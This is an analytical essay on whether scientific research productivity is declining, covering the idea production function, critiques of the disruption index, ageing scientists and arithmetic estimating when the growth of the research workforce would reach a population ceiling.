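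Using absolute numbers changes the conclusion about chips, because it makes chip research look far more productive over time. Transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher was therefore adding more than 150,000 times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

For the economy as a whole, the switch makes much less difference. Total factor productivity roughly tripled while research effort rose 23-fold, so the gain per researcher still fell by a factor of about 13 in absolute terms, compared with 41 in percentage terms. Corn yields only about doubled, so measuring them in bushels would reduce the 52-fold fall to about 26-fold.

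In the idea production function with λ = 1, the absolute gain per researcher is α × A^(1−β). This gain rises over time if β is below 1, as it is for chips, and falls if β is above 1, as it is for crops and the economy. If β is exactly 1, the gain stays constant, as it does for the imaginary team whose ten discoveries a year always add ten points.

Comparing the growth rates of research effort and technology makes even less difference. In the United States, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year and technology by about 1.5 per cent, and the ratio between these rates may well be stable. But the idea production function also implies a stable ratio in its steady state, g/n = λ/β, where g is the growth rate of technology and n is that of research effort. The problem therefore remains under this comparison, because technology growth of 1.5 per cent a year still requires research effort to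 grow by more than 4 per cent a year.

Data on medicine also weaken the objection. New drugs are counted in absolute numbers, not percentages, and the number of new drugs per unit of research effort still fell fivefold.

Webb's defence is good for transistors, but less obviously right for a vaccine or a new kind of engine. Bloom and his co-authors concede that they defined ideas as percentage improvements for convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

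The dispute affects how much research effort must grow to sustain growth of 1.5 per cent a year. With a β of 3, effort has to grow by 4.5 per cent a year. If the critics were right that each researcher produces constant absolute gains, β would be 1 and effort would have to grow by only 1.5 per cent a year. A fixed workforce would also do better, doubling the level of technology in about 67 years, by which time growth would have slowed from 1.5 to 0.75 per cent. Many people might not mind such a gentle decline, but the estimates of β for the whole economy, which run from 2.5 to 3.4, do not support it.

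### Alexander's null hypothesis

Scott Alexander left the 2018 conference on the paper thinking that its result should not have surprised anyone. He argued that constant progress in response to exponentially growing input "ought to be our null hypothesis", the thing to expect until somebody shows otherwise. He reasoned that if progress were instead proportional to the number of researchers, absurd conclusions would follow.

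American economic growth was about 2 per cent in 1930, and by his figures there are now 25 times as many researchers. If growth had risen in proportion, it would now be 50 per cent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. (Eighteen years at that rate would give $44 million, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) Life expectancy at 65, he wrote, was rising by about two years per decade in 1930. If that rate had grown in proportion to the number of medical researchers, it would have reached ten years per decade by about 1955, and nobody would have died of old age since.

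These two examples rule out the idea that progress is simply proportional to effort. They use the same test that Jones applied to Romer's model, with more memorable numbers. One of the inputs looks too high, since Bloom and his co-authors put the gain in life expectancy at 65 at 0.9 years per decade since 1950, but with half that input the example would still predict immortality, at a later date.

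His other examples compare the number of great achievements with the number of people who might produce them. Psychology began with perhaps ten people, who found ten insights that still fill the introductory textbooks. There are now about 100,000 experimental psychologists, but they do not produce 100,000 such insights in a generation. The ancient Greeks had perhaps a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet they measured the Earth and worked out geometry. Shakespeare's England had 1 per cent of the population of today's English-speaking world, which does not seem to have a hundred writers as good as him. Marathon times have improved no faster than before, although the world has five times as many people as in 1900 and hundreds more marathons.

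This evidence is much weaker. Athens and Elizabethan London are famous because they were exceptional, so Alexander is comparing the best moments of the past with an ordinary year in the present. He admits that hindsight makes Shakespeare's rank hard to judge. Playwrights also do not use up good plays the way chemists use up easily discovered elements, and the human body limits how fast runners can go. An explanation that fits chips, tragedies and marathons equally well probably leaves out much of the detail of each.

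The Greek case is also evidence against Alexander's suspicion that the graph of research effort and progress would keep the same shape back to antiquity. He may be right if he means that effort has always grown faster than progress. But the percentage rate of progress has certainly not been constant since Athens, as his own essay about 1960 shows.

The idea production function accounts for this better. If the number of scientists grew a thousandfold over some 2,300 years, it grew by about 0.3 per cent a year. With λ/β at about a third, technology should have improved by about 0.1 per cent a year on average, doubling once in 700 years. In the twentieth century American research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, and the same ratio gives technological improvement of about 1.4 per cent a year. Steady progress at the modern rate therefore requires research effort to grow at the modern rate,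 which it has done for only a very small part of history.

Someone at the conference objected that science must then stagnate once it runs out of people. Alexander pointed to the record of long trends and to a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to start doing science in about thirty years. His argument makes the findings less mysterious and perhaps less of a scandal for universities, but it doesn't remove the limit. He seems to have known this, since machines would be another way to supply the growing input.

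### Newer evidence, to 2026

Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, report that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1987 to 2007, and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. Growth in total factor productivity also fell to nearly zero. The slowdown affected both leading firms and followers, in both advanced and lagging industries. Research spending rose over the same period, and Lashkari and Pearce conclude that research became less productive, with no drop in the effort to innovate.

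This agrees with Bloom and his co-authors that research productivity fell, but the idea production function does not explain the fall. In that equation, research gets harder because technology has advanced. If manufacturing technology barely advanced after 2010, research should have stopped getting harder, and the additional spending should have raised growth. Something else must have changed. Weak demand, poor measurement or a lack of competition can reduce measured research productivity without changing the supply of ideas.

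*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* mentions one such possibility, that established firms may be spending more of their research money on defending their market position, which would raise effort without raising growth. The paper also does not rule out that research on existing products might be getting harder while research on entirely new ones stays as productive as ever, provided that the number of people working on new ones has not grown. The authors think this unlikely, because they know of no model in which a growing population would leave that number unchanged.

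Companies may keep raising their research budgets even if research is becoming less productive, because a 1 per cent improvement brings in more profit in a larger market. A chip company that sells to the whole world can afford many more engineers for each 1 per cent improvement than one that sold to a few laboratories in 1971. Rising budgets are therefore compatible with falling research productivity, although they do not prove it.

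Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* most directly challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, arguing that they may instead have become harder to sell. US Census Bureau records matched to patents give this some support. Over the past four decades, innovation's contribution to firms' growth has not fallen, while growth not explained by patents has declined. If this is right, laboratories are still producing useful ideas, and the problem arises somewhere between patenting an idea and selling it.

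Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since a firm can take out more of them for the same amount of work. The argument also does not apply where Bloom and his co-authors measured a physical result, such as transistors on a chip or bushels from an acre, because those numbers do not depend on how well anyone sells the product. The argument could still explain a good part of the decline in the company data and some of the decline in the whole economy. If so, the β of about 3 partly measures how well markets spread and reward new ideas, and better competition policy might lower it without adding researchers.

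## 2009 to 2026: is science already slowing?

The case for a limit in the 2070s assumes that science has kept up its pace so far. Since 2009, researchers have tested this by tracing inventors' careers, asking scientists to rank past discoveries, and counting citations among tens of millions of papers. Most of these measures suggest a slowdown, but many describe the average scientist or paper rather than science as a whole.

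### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008, published in a journal in 2009), the economist Benjamin Jones offered a reason why research gets harder even if good ideas never run out. (He is not the Charles Jones who revised Romer's model.) Each generation has to learn what earlier ones found before it can add anything, and as knowledge accumulates, there is more to learn. A young inventor can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

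His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin, who joined them, was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 fields of technology he examined. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which he interprets as specialisation rising by about 6 per cent a decade. Patents do not give ages, so he used a public website to find birth dates for about 56,000 inventors. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The inventors he found were not a random sample, but adjusting for the known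 differences had little effect.

Fields with more underlying knowledge have larger teams and narrower specialists. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet in 31 of the 36 fields, inventors typically got their first patent at 29. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required many more years of study but paid no better, so inventors in difficult fields learn a smaller part of the field instead of studying for longer.

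In his model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as using up the easy discoveries. His data allow a rough estimate of its size. If inventors start 0.66 years later each decade, then after seven decades they lose about four and a half years, a little over a tenth of a 40-year career. American research productivity fell 41-fold in about that time, so the lost years explain almost none of the fall. Larger teams explain more of it. If a patent was worth as much in 1999 as in 1975, needing 35 per cent more people to produce it means that productivity fell by about 1.2 per cent a year, roughly a quarter of the rate that Bloom and his co-authors measured. The rest would have to come from inventors knowing too little outside their own speciality, or from something else.

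Academic scientists have faced a longer delay. According to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), researchers with PhDs received their first grant from the US National Institutes of Health at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. This rise of more than two years per decade is over three times the rise among Jones's inventors. Jones's age limits would hide some long delays among inventors, but the gap is large enough to suggest that scientists were waiting for money as well as learning more.

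### Ranking the Nobel prizes

In 2018, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. A physicist might choose between the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. In physics, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, according to the description of the method quoted on the blog Nanopolitan (2018). Collison and Nielsen then worked out how often a discovery from one decade would be chosen over a discovery from another.

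Physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed. In *Science is getting harder*, the economist Matt Clancy describes physics as broadly declining after that. Chemistry and medicine did better in the second half of the 20th century than in the first, with no clear trend within the second half.

The survey stops at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen explain, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), that only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had yet won a prize, which they took as a bad sign in itself. Clancy finds a similar delay across physics, chemistry and medicine combined. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of prizewinning papers had appeared in the 20 years before the award, but by 2015 only about half had. Clancy doubts that committees may simply be rewarding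 a backlog of older scientists before they die, because a committee that is impressed enough still moves quickly. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, for example, won in 2020 for CRISPR gene editing, less than a decade after their main discoveries.

The number of Nobel prizes does not increase as science grows, so the survey compares only the very best work of each period. Clancy argues that the best discoveries should look more important when many more scientists are making them, and since 1950 they have not. This is good evidence that research productivity has fallen, but not that progress has slowed in chemistry or medicine, where a much larger workforce seems to have produced winners of about the same quality. Progress in physics does look slower, though physicists who learned from textbooks full of quantum mechanics may rate its founders too highly.

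### Lifespans, chips and patents

In their 2019 review, Cowen and Southwood concluded that scientific progress has slowed, at least by many available measures. Some of their evidence concerns total results rather than results per scientist. American life expectancy rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century, about twice its pace since 1950. Chip makers used to introduce a new generation of technology every two years, but since 2014 they have arguably taken four.

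The early gains in life expectancy owed a lot to clean water and to keeping infants alive. Saving a baby adds far more years of life than saving a 70-year-old, so life expectancy could rise more slowly even if medicine improved as fast as before. It is harder to find a similar explanation for the slowdown in chips.

The number of patents has risen, but an index of breakthrough patents described by Cowen and Southwood reached a local peak in the 1990s and then fell steeply. The index covers the top 5 per cent of patents by quality, which other researchers identified from citations and from wording that was new at the time and common in later patents.

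They are more sceptical about measures per head. Jonathan Huebner took a list of 7,198 advances since the Dark Ages, divided the number in each period by world population, and found a decline. But a new drug can treat everyone, however many people there are, so population growth makes progress look slower on this measure without making anyone worse off. Total progress is the relevant measure of whether science can keep its current pace, and Huebner's count of advances rose massively over the whole period.

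### How the disruption index works

The most widely reported evidence of a slowdown comes from citations. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it and stop citing what came before. If it only extends earlier work, they should cite both. The disruption index measures where a paper falls between these two cases.

Take a paper F that cites two older papers, A and B. Collect the later papers that cite F, A or B and count three groups:

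i = papers that cite F but neither A nor B

j = papers that cite F and also A or B

k = papers that cite A or B but not F

disruption index = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The index runs from −1, when everyone who cites F also cites its references, to 1, when everyone cites F alone. Suppose there are ten later papers, of which six cite only F, two cite F with an older paper, and two cite only the older papers. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Two small changes, neither involving the science in F, move it a long way:

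| Case | i | j | k | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Three later authors add A to their reference lists | 3 | 5 | 2 | −0.2 |
| The database has no record of what F cited | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The index also ignores how much attention a paper gets, so a minor paper can score as disruptive. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that a paper needs only three later papers to score 0.33, if two cite it without citing its references and one cites both.

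Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from 1945 to 2010, according to *The Innovation Paradox* (2023). They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that both had become less disruptive. Wu, Wu and colleagues have since collected 105 studies of the question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), and the large majority find a decline.

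One of those studies covers 41 million papers. The share with a positive index fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed. Park, Leahey and Funk had found the same thing. If the index does measure disruption, scientists have made about the same number of disruptive discoveries each year, and each discovery has taken more and more scientists.

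### Missing references and longer reference lists

The best-known criticism is based on the third row of the table. Some papers in the databases have no recorded references, and any of these that have been cited get the maximum score of 1. If such gaps are more common among older papers, the average score will fall as record-keeping improves. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that this artefact produces the decline.

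Park and his co-authors replied in 2025, using their critics' dataset, version of the index and regression model. According to a summary by Wu and colleagues, they still found a statistically significant decline, as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Wu and colleagues add that the critics' own regression contains a significant decline that the critics did not discuss. Three of the summary's five authors wrote the 2023 paper, so it gives one side of the dispute.

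The reply makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline, but it doesn't show how much of the decline they do explain, because with 22 million papers even a small decline is statistically significant. The comparison with Nobel winners is impressive only if the index places them far above the average paper.

The second row of the table is a more serious problem, because it involves no errors in the data. Reference lists have grown, and Clancy notes that most of the added citations are to older work. The longer a reference list is, the more likely it is to include both a paper and something that paper cited. Petersen and colleagues studied 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and concluded that, after adjusting for such effects, any trend was "at the level of noise". Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline came before 1990, and that the study left out papers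 with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, which might include disruptive work. These objections are fair if the study is read as a history of the whole period since 1945, but 1995 to 2015 is more relevant to whether science is slowing now.

Other studies don't use citations. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others report similar declines for car models, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints. Wu and colleagues see this variety as a sign that the decline is real. The declines could also arise because later work in any genre has more predecessors to resemble. Woodblock printers did not depend on grant committees or run short of subjects, so a decline in their work is weak evidence about physics.

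AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and fetal surgery did so over the period studied. Highly disruptive patents also recovered after 2008, especially in information technology. These exceptions are mostly in young or fast-changing fields. Perhaps each field uses up its easy discoveries, and overall progress depends on how often new fields open.

Clancy reports that Staša Milojević drew 10,000 topics at random from the titles of each year's papers and counted how many were different. The number rose through most of the twentieth century, levelled off gradually after the 1970s and has recently fallen slightly. The total number of topics can still grow, because there are more papers each year. From 1999 to 2013, the number of keywords that authors chose for their papers grew, but more slowly than the number of papers.

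Clancy also counted how often American patents cite recent research, since inventors have less reason than academics to flatter senior colleagues by citing them. Among patents that cite any papers, the average number of cited papers from the previous five years fell modestly, from about 4 in 2000 to under 3.5 in 2015.

### Older scientists

A 2026 study in *Science* by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans links the decline to ageing. As scientists get older, their papers become more novel but less disruptive. Novel papers here are those that cite older research in new combinations (Pittwire, 2026). The study covered more than 12.5 million scientists who published at least three works between 1960 and 2020 (Chemistry World, *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age*).

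Scientists also cite older papers as their careers go on, with the average age of those papers rising by about a month each year, according to The Jerusalem Post. Evans thinks their audience is partly to blame, and in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, he compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans only want the old hits.

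Larrègue and Gingras accept that younger and older scientists cite differently, but they do not accept that this difference measures creativity. The study also compares countries, and they used its data to identify the ones at the top of the graph. Iraq came first, with a positive index for 57.5 per cent of its papers, followed by Nigeria with 56 per cent. China ranked 66th with 26.9 per cent, although average career length was almost the same in all three countries, between 5.2 and 5.5 years. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged about 2,600 authors each, and the ten lowest averaged about 40,000.

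Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or underfunded systems may replace international references with local ones. That is much more plausible than Iraqi scientists having made many revolutionary discoveries that went unnoticed, so the comparison between countries provides almost no evidence about age.

The results for individuals are stronger. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive tenth fell sharply with career age in every field. But the average disruption index was falling for everyone while these scientists worked, so separating the effect of age from that of the calendar year requires care.

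Cui and his co-authors also tried to show that ageing causes the change by comparing the age of references in American and British papers before and after 1994, when the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics. They concluded that the reform made American scientists cite older literature. According to Larrègue and Gingras, the difference is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999 and amounts to about 0.3 years. Over a longer period, the average age of references has risen in both countries.

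Ageing among scientists would affect how long science can keep its current pace, even if its effect so far has been small. When the number of new scientists stops growing, the average scientist gets older. If older scientists do less of the work that opens new fields, research productivity will fall faster just when research effort stops rising.

### Used-up discoveries, worse institutions or misleading measures

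If scientists have used up the easy discoveries, research productivity should fall however research is managed, and new fields should do better than old ones. Both seem to be true. Research productivity fell even at the chip companies that Bloom and his co-authors studied, which do not depend on academic grant committees. The burden of knowledge should have similar effects, but it should ease if somebody finds a faster way to learn. This explanation barely changes the limit, because the usual calculations already assume that research gets harder at its past rate.

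Others blame how institutions manage research. The science writer Philip Ball lists weak incentives for young researchers to take risks, findings split into ever smaller papers, cautious review panels, and scientists too busy with administration and grant applications to do research. Cowen and Southwood also think science has become too bureaucratic. They suspect that some people counted as researchers spend much of their time on other duties, which would make research productivity appear to fall more than it has.

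The best evidence for this would come from comparing similar scientists in the same field who work under different rules. Those with long grants and little paperwork should do clearly better than the others if institutions are the problem, and about as well if discoveries have become harder. The retirement study is broadly this kind of comparison, but it found a small effect and measured how old the references were, not what was discovered.

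Fixing institutions could delay the limit, but probably not indefinitely. American research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so a reform that doubled it once would delay the limit by about 13 years. If institutions are still getting worse, a reform that stopped the deterioration would delay it much longer. If that deterioration causes half of the yearly decline in research productivity, stopping it would lower β for the whole economy from about 3 to 1.5. Research effort would then have to grow by 2.25 per cent a year, instead of 4.5, to keep technology improving by 1.5 per cent a year.

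The disruption index is not used to calculate the limit, so the limit would be the same even if every critic of the index were right. A constant error in the productivity figures would not change it either. Suppose technology improved by 2.5 per cent a year while statisticians recorded 1.5. Research effort still grew by 4.5 per cent a year, and it would have to keep growing at that rate to sustain the true rate of improvement. Only an error that grew over time could make steady progress look like a slowdown.

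Free internet services are the most commonly suggested source of such an error. Cowen and Southwood cite an estimate that Americans value them at about $106 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of national output. The economist Chad Syverson conservatively estimated that the productivity slowdown had cost the United States a cumulative $2.7 trillion since the end of 2004. Productivity growth also slowed by similar amounts in countries with much smaller technology industries. Some progress may go unmeasured, but it looks far too small to explain the slowdown.

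### The productivity record

Figures that Cowen and Southwood quote for American total factor productivity show how much the answer depends on the starting date:

| Period | Yearly growth of total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | well over 2% |
| 1948–1973 | about 2% |
| 1973–1995 | about 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | 2% or more at times |
| From the financial crisis to the late 2010s | well below 1% |

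From 1973 onward, the rate can look low except for one good decade in the middle, but the record since 1919 looks like a long decline. A constant rate of about 1.5 per cent is a fair average for the past several decades, but it doesn't describe any one of them well.

Productivity growth has slowed in other rich countries as well as the United States. After 2005, output per hour grew less than half as fast as in the previous decade in Germany, France and Britain, and about half as fast in Japan. In the United States, its growth fell from about 2.6 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The slowdown has lasted into the present decade in American manufacturing, where total factor productivity hardly grew between 2010 and 2022.

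Bloom and colleagues take no position on whether the slowdown will last, but note that if it does, it strengthens their case that ideas are getting harder to find. A simpler cause could be that rich countries were adding researchers too slowly. Cowen and Southwood report that the number of scientists was growing by over 4 per cent a year worldwide, but by only 1.6 per cent in North America, 1.5 per cent in the European Union and 1.9 per cent in Japan, while much of the fastest growth was in countries behind the scientific frontier. With a β of 3, research effort growing by 1.6 per cent a year sustains progress of only about 0.5 per cent a year. Research spending grew faster than the number of scientists, so the rate of progress rich countries can sustain is probably higher than this, but the shortage of new researchers may already have begun to reduce it.

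If science is already slowing, the current rate of productivity growth is 0.7 per cent a year, not the usual figure of 1.5 per cent. Maintaining it would take research effort growing by about 2.1 per cent a year, less than half of what 1.5 per cent requires. Science would reach the limit later, but only because the pace to maintain is slower.

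## 2018 to 2026: putting a date on the limit

Somebody at the 2018 conference on research productivity told Scott Alexander that science must stagnate soon if steady progress takes ever more researchers, because eventually everyone who could plausibly do research will be doing it. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. According to his account on Slate Star Codex, his blog at the time, Alexander replied that the "Gods Of Straight Lines" tend to beat common sense. He meant that people who declare that an exponential trend can't possibly continue have a very bad record. He added that AI might end the shortage of people.

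Most people in the room seem to have taken neither side. When the moderator asked whether a concerted effort could fix the decline in research productivity, nearly everyone raised a hand to say yes, and Alexander worried that they were insane.

Nobody in his account says when the people would run out, and how worrying the objection is depends almost entirely on that.

### What keeps a trend line straight

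Alexander's best example is the transistor. Extrapolating Moore's law in 1970 gave ten billion transistors on a chip within 40 years, which sounded absurd but was roughly right. Over that period, however, chip makers and their suppliers increased their research effort 18-fold. The objector was asking about the supply of researchers. The trend is good evidence that the industry could find 18 times as many, but it is no evidence that Moore's law would have held without them.

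Alexander has since given much the same explanation himself. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, he considers whether the next big advance in AI will be harder to find than the last. He answers that fields gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant.

The researcher share also has a known maximum, whereas nobody in 1970 could have said how many transistors would eventually fit on a chip.

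His example from antiquity works less well. He imagines a futurist in ancient Greece who extrapolates the growth of the world economy and correctly concludes that the world will be fifty thousand times richer in two thousand years. At a constant rate, the economy would have to double every 128 years, and the Greeks saw nothing close to that rate. By Alexander's own account in *1960*, the world's population barely grew between 2000 and 1000 BC, and people had about the same income everywhere. A Greek who assumed growth would continue at its current rate would have guessed far too low. One who extrapolated the acceleration would have predicted well for two thousand years, then badly after 1960. The good record of straight-line extrapolation depends on which trend one extends, and the right trend is easier to pick in hindsight.

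Alexander acknowledges that trends can change, noting that Moore's law is slowing and that the Dark Ages and the Industrial Revolution shifted every long-run indicator. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines. The record then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because the last kind of engine had reached its limit and nobody wanted to pay for the next.

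The other half of his reply is better because it names something that could replace the missing people. *From AGI to ASI* calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on research. The paper considers it plausible to run that many, if not immediately, then after a few more years of technological progress. It also describes a possible obstacle, Lerchner's hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human work cannot get beyond the concepts people already have. That is a philosophical argument about experience rather than a measurement, and much useful research needs no new concepts.

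In the comments under *1960*, Alexander wrote that an AI assistant might double what a researcher gets done, but a second assistant would not triple it. Assistants of this kind raise research effort only once. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to do research themselves, in numbers that grow with the money spent on them.

So the objector was right about human researchers, for whom a ceiling exists. Whether it comes "soon" is a matter of arithmetic.

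### From a ceiling to a date

The estimate that science will run short of people in the 2070s has no identifiable author. Alexander gives no such date in the 2018 essay, or in his later ones about trends and population. It takes only three numbers to reconstruct the date: the number of researchers now (S), the largest number the world could have (C), and the yearly growth in research effort that the current rate of progress requires (g). After T years of growth the number of researchers is S × e^(gT). Setting that equal to C and solving for T gives:

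T = ln(C/S) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm.

S is based on 9.5 million researchers in a world with 4 billion workers. Both are round numbers, but a 10 per cent error in either would move the date by only two or three years. Researchers are counted in full-time equivalents. In the UNESCO statistics that Our World in Data (2025) republishes, a professor who spends half her working hours on research counts as half a researcher. These statistics cover companies as well as universities, and the humanities and arts as well as science and engineering.

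Nobody knows how large C could be, but one way to choose a value is to look at the countries with the highest proportion of researchers. SDSN (2026), a network that scores countries on the United Nations' development goals, sets a long-term objective of 15 researchers per 1,000 employed people, the average of the best performers. With 4 billion workers, that would be 60 million researchers. In UNESCO figures for 2018, listed in IndexMundi's *Researchers in R&D (per million people)*, Denmark ranks first with 8,066 researchers per million inhabitants, followed by South Korea with 7,980 and Sweden with 7,536. If the whole world matched Denmark, its 8.3 billion people would include about 67 million researchers, or 1.7 per cent of its workers.

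For g, the usual figure is 4.3 per cent a year, the rate at which American research effort grew between the 1930s and the 2000s. With a ceiling of 1.7 per cent of workers, or 68 million researchers:

T = ln(68/9.5) / 0.043 = 1.97 / 0.043 = 46 years

Counting from 2026, the world reaches the ceiling in 2072. SDSN's slightly lower figure gives 43 years, or 2069. These dates are plain arithmetic on rough inputs, not a published forecast, and other reasonable inputs give very different ones:

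| Yearly growth in research effort | Ceiling of 1.5% of workers | 1.7% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (American research effort, 1930s–2000s) | 2069 | 2072 | 2097 | 2113 |
| 3.3% (effective researchers worldwide, 1930–2020) | 2082 | 2086 | 2118 | 2139 |
| 3.0% (researchers in the OECD, China and Russia, 1994–2015) | 2087 | 2092 | 2128 | 2151 |
| 2.3% (tenfold growth per century) | 2106 | 2112 | 2158 | 2189 |

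Only one of the sixteen dates falls in the 2070s, and it combines two measures that don't really belong together. The 4.3 per cent is the growth rate of research effort, measured as research spending divided by a graduate's wage. If a laboratory buys more expensive microscopes, its research effort rises on this measure even if nobody new joins. A ceiling on the number of people does not directly limit such growth. The growth rate can also drop to 3.3 per cent with a different wage measure.

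The second and third rows are closer to counts of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports a twentyfold increase since 1930, which gives the 3.3 per cent. If the world can reach only the share that the leading countries have now, these rows put the limit between 2082 and 2092. That is a slightly better estimate than the early 2070s, but not by enough to rely much on the difference.

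The last row uses a number from Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, where Alexander wrote in 2022 that science needs about ten times as many researchers each century to make up for the easy discoveries it has used up. He added that the number was "probably way off", and it does look low, since growth of 4.3 per cent a year comes to about 74-fold in a century. He also inferred that without more researchers, science would become ten times slower each century. In the idea production function, the same number implies a slowdown of only about 3.3 times in the first century, because research gets harder more slowly when progress slows.

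### How firm the ceiling is

SDSN's 15 per 1,000 is a target, not the point at which a country runs out of people who could do research. Denmark could presumably employ more researchers if it wanted to pay for them. Each doubling of the ceiling delays the limit by 16 years at 4.3 per cent growth, or by 21 years at 3.3 per cent.

Even the Danish share, however, is ambitious for the world as a whole. The world now has about 1,100 researchers per million people, a seventh of the Danish figure. For the world to reach 68 million researchers, India and Nigeria would have to match Denmark's share within about half a century, or some other countries would have to far exceed it.

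Estimates of how many researchers exist also differ. John Q (2025), in *Will Fewer Kids mean Fewer Scientists*, puts the number of active researchers at about 3 million. He starts from an estimate that 1.5 million people have Google Scholar profiles and guesses that they are at least half of all active researchers. As a check, he divides the roughly 150 million documents in Google Scholar by an assumed 50 per researcher, which also gives 3 million.

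Starting from 3 million researchers instead of 9.5 million moves the date in the worked example from 2072 to 2099. But the 3 million is John Q's count of people who publish, while the Danish and SDSN figures include industrial researchers who may never publish. A calculation that uses his count also needs a lower ceiling, which removes most of the extra 27 years.

He uses his estimate to argue that a world of a billion people could still support science. Three million researchers would be 0.3 per cent of that population, or perhaps 1 per cent with assistants and technicians. He calculates that if 40 per cent of young people went to university, as they do in rich countries, 2.5 per cent of undergraduates would need to take science degrees and a third of those would need to go on to graduate study. He adds that a smaller finance industry would free some very able people for research.

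This is a good answer to the claim that a smaller population could not have as many scientists as today. But it doesn't show that science would keep its pace, because steady progress requires a growing number of researchers and his number stays constant.

The formula assumes that the research workforce grows at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and then immediately stops growing, which is certainly false. Growth would more likely taper off, as on Price's logistic curve. If research effort is growing by 4.3 per cent a year now and follows such a curve towards 68 million, it will reach half the ceiling in about 2062 and will then be growing by only 2.5 per cent a year. Progress would already have slowed noticeably by then. For a given ceiling and growth rate, the dates in the table are therefore the latest possible, and a central forecast of when science falls behind would be earlier.

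### How many people there will be

Population growth raises the ceiling, so the forecasts matter, although they matter less than the public argument about birth rates might suggest.

Forecasters disagree by almost half a century about when the world's population will peak. In the projections Alexander used in 2022, it levels off a little after 2100. The United Nations' 2024 revision projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected a peak of about 9.7 billion in 2064. Fernández-Villaverde and Hanson both expect the peak in about 30 years, which would be the 2050s.

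The differences between the population forecasts hardly change the date. If the world had 10.3 billion people instead of 8.3 billion and the same share could do research, the ceiling would be 24 per cent higher. That would delay the limit by 5 years at 4.3 per cent annual growth and by 6.5 years at 3.3 per cent. A population of 9.7 billion would delay it by 3.6 and 4.7 years at the same growth rates. The two forecasts peak about 20 years apart, but the dates they give for the limit differ by less than two years.

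Lindsey (2023), in *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns*, argues that the researcher share would eventually hit a ceiling even if population growth had continued. American research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year while the population grew by just over 1 per cent, and the difference had to come from moving more of the workforce into research. World population quadrupled in the twentieth century, growing by about 1.4 per cent a year. If the workforce grew at that rate indefinitely, the ceiling would grow with it, and research effort would gain on the ceiling by only 2.9 per cent a year. By the formula, research effort would still reach the ceiling, but in 2094 instead of 2072, and the world would by then have about 21 billion people.

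Total population slightly overstates the supply of future researchers. The working-age population peaks earlier than the total, because large generations still count in the total after they retire.

Where people live matters as well. In the projections that Alexander used, China falls from 1.4 billion people to 800 million by 2100 and Japan from 125 million to 70 million. India rises to 1.8 billion around 2060 and then shrinks. The United States grows from 330 million to 430 million, mostly through immigration, while sub-Saharan Africa provides most of the world's growth. The world's population would therefore shift toward countries with few researchers, so Lindsey wants more immigration into the leading countries and more research in India, China and Africa.

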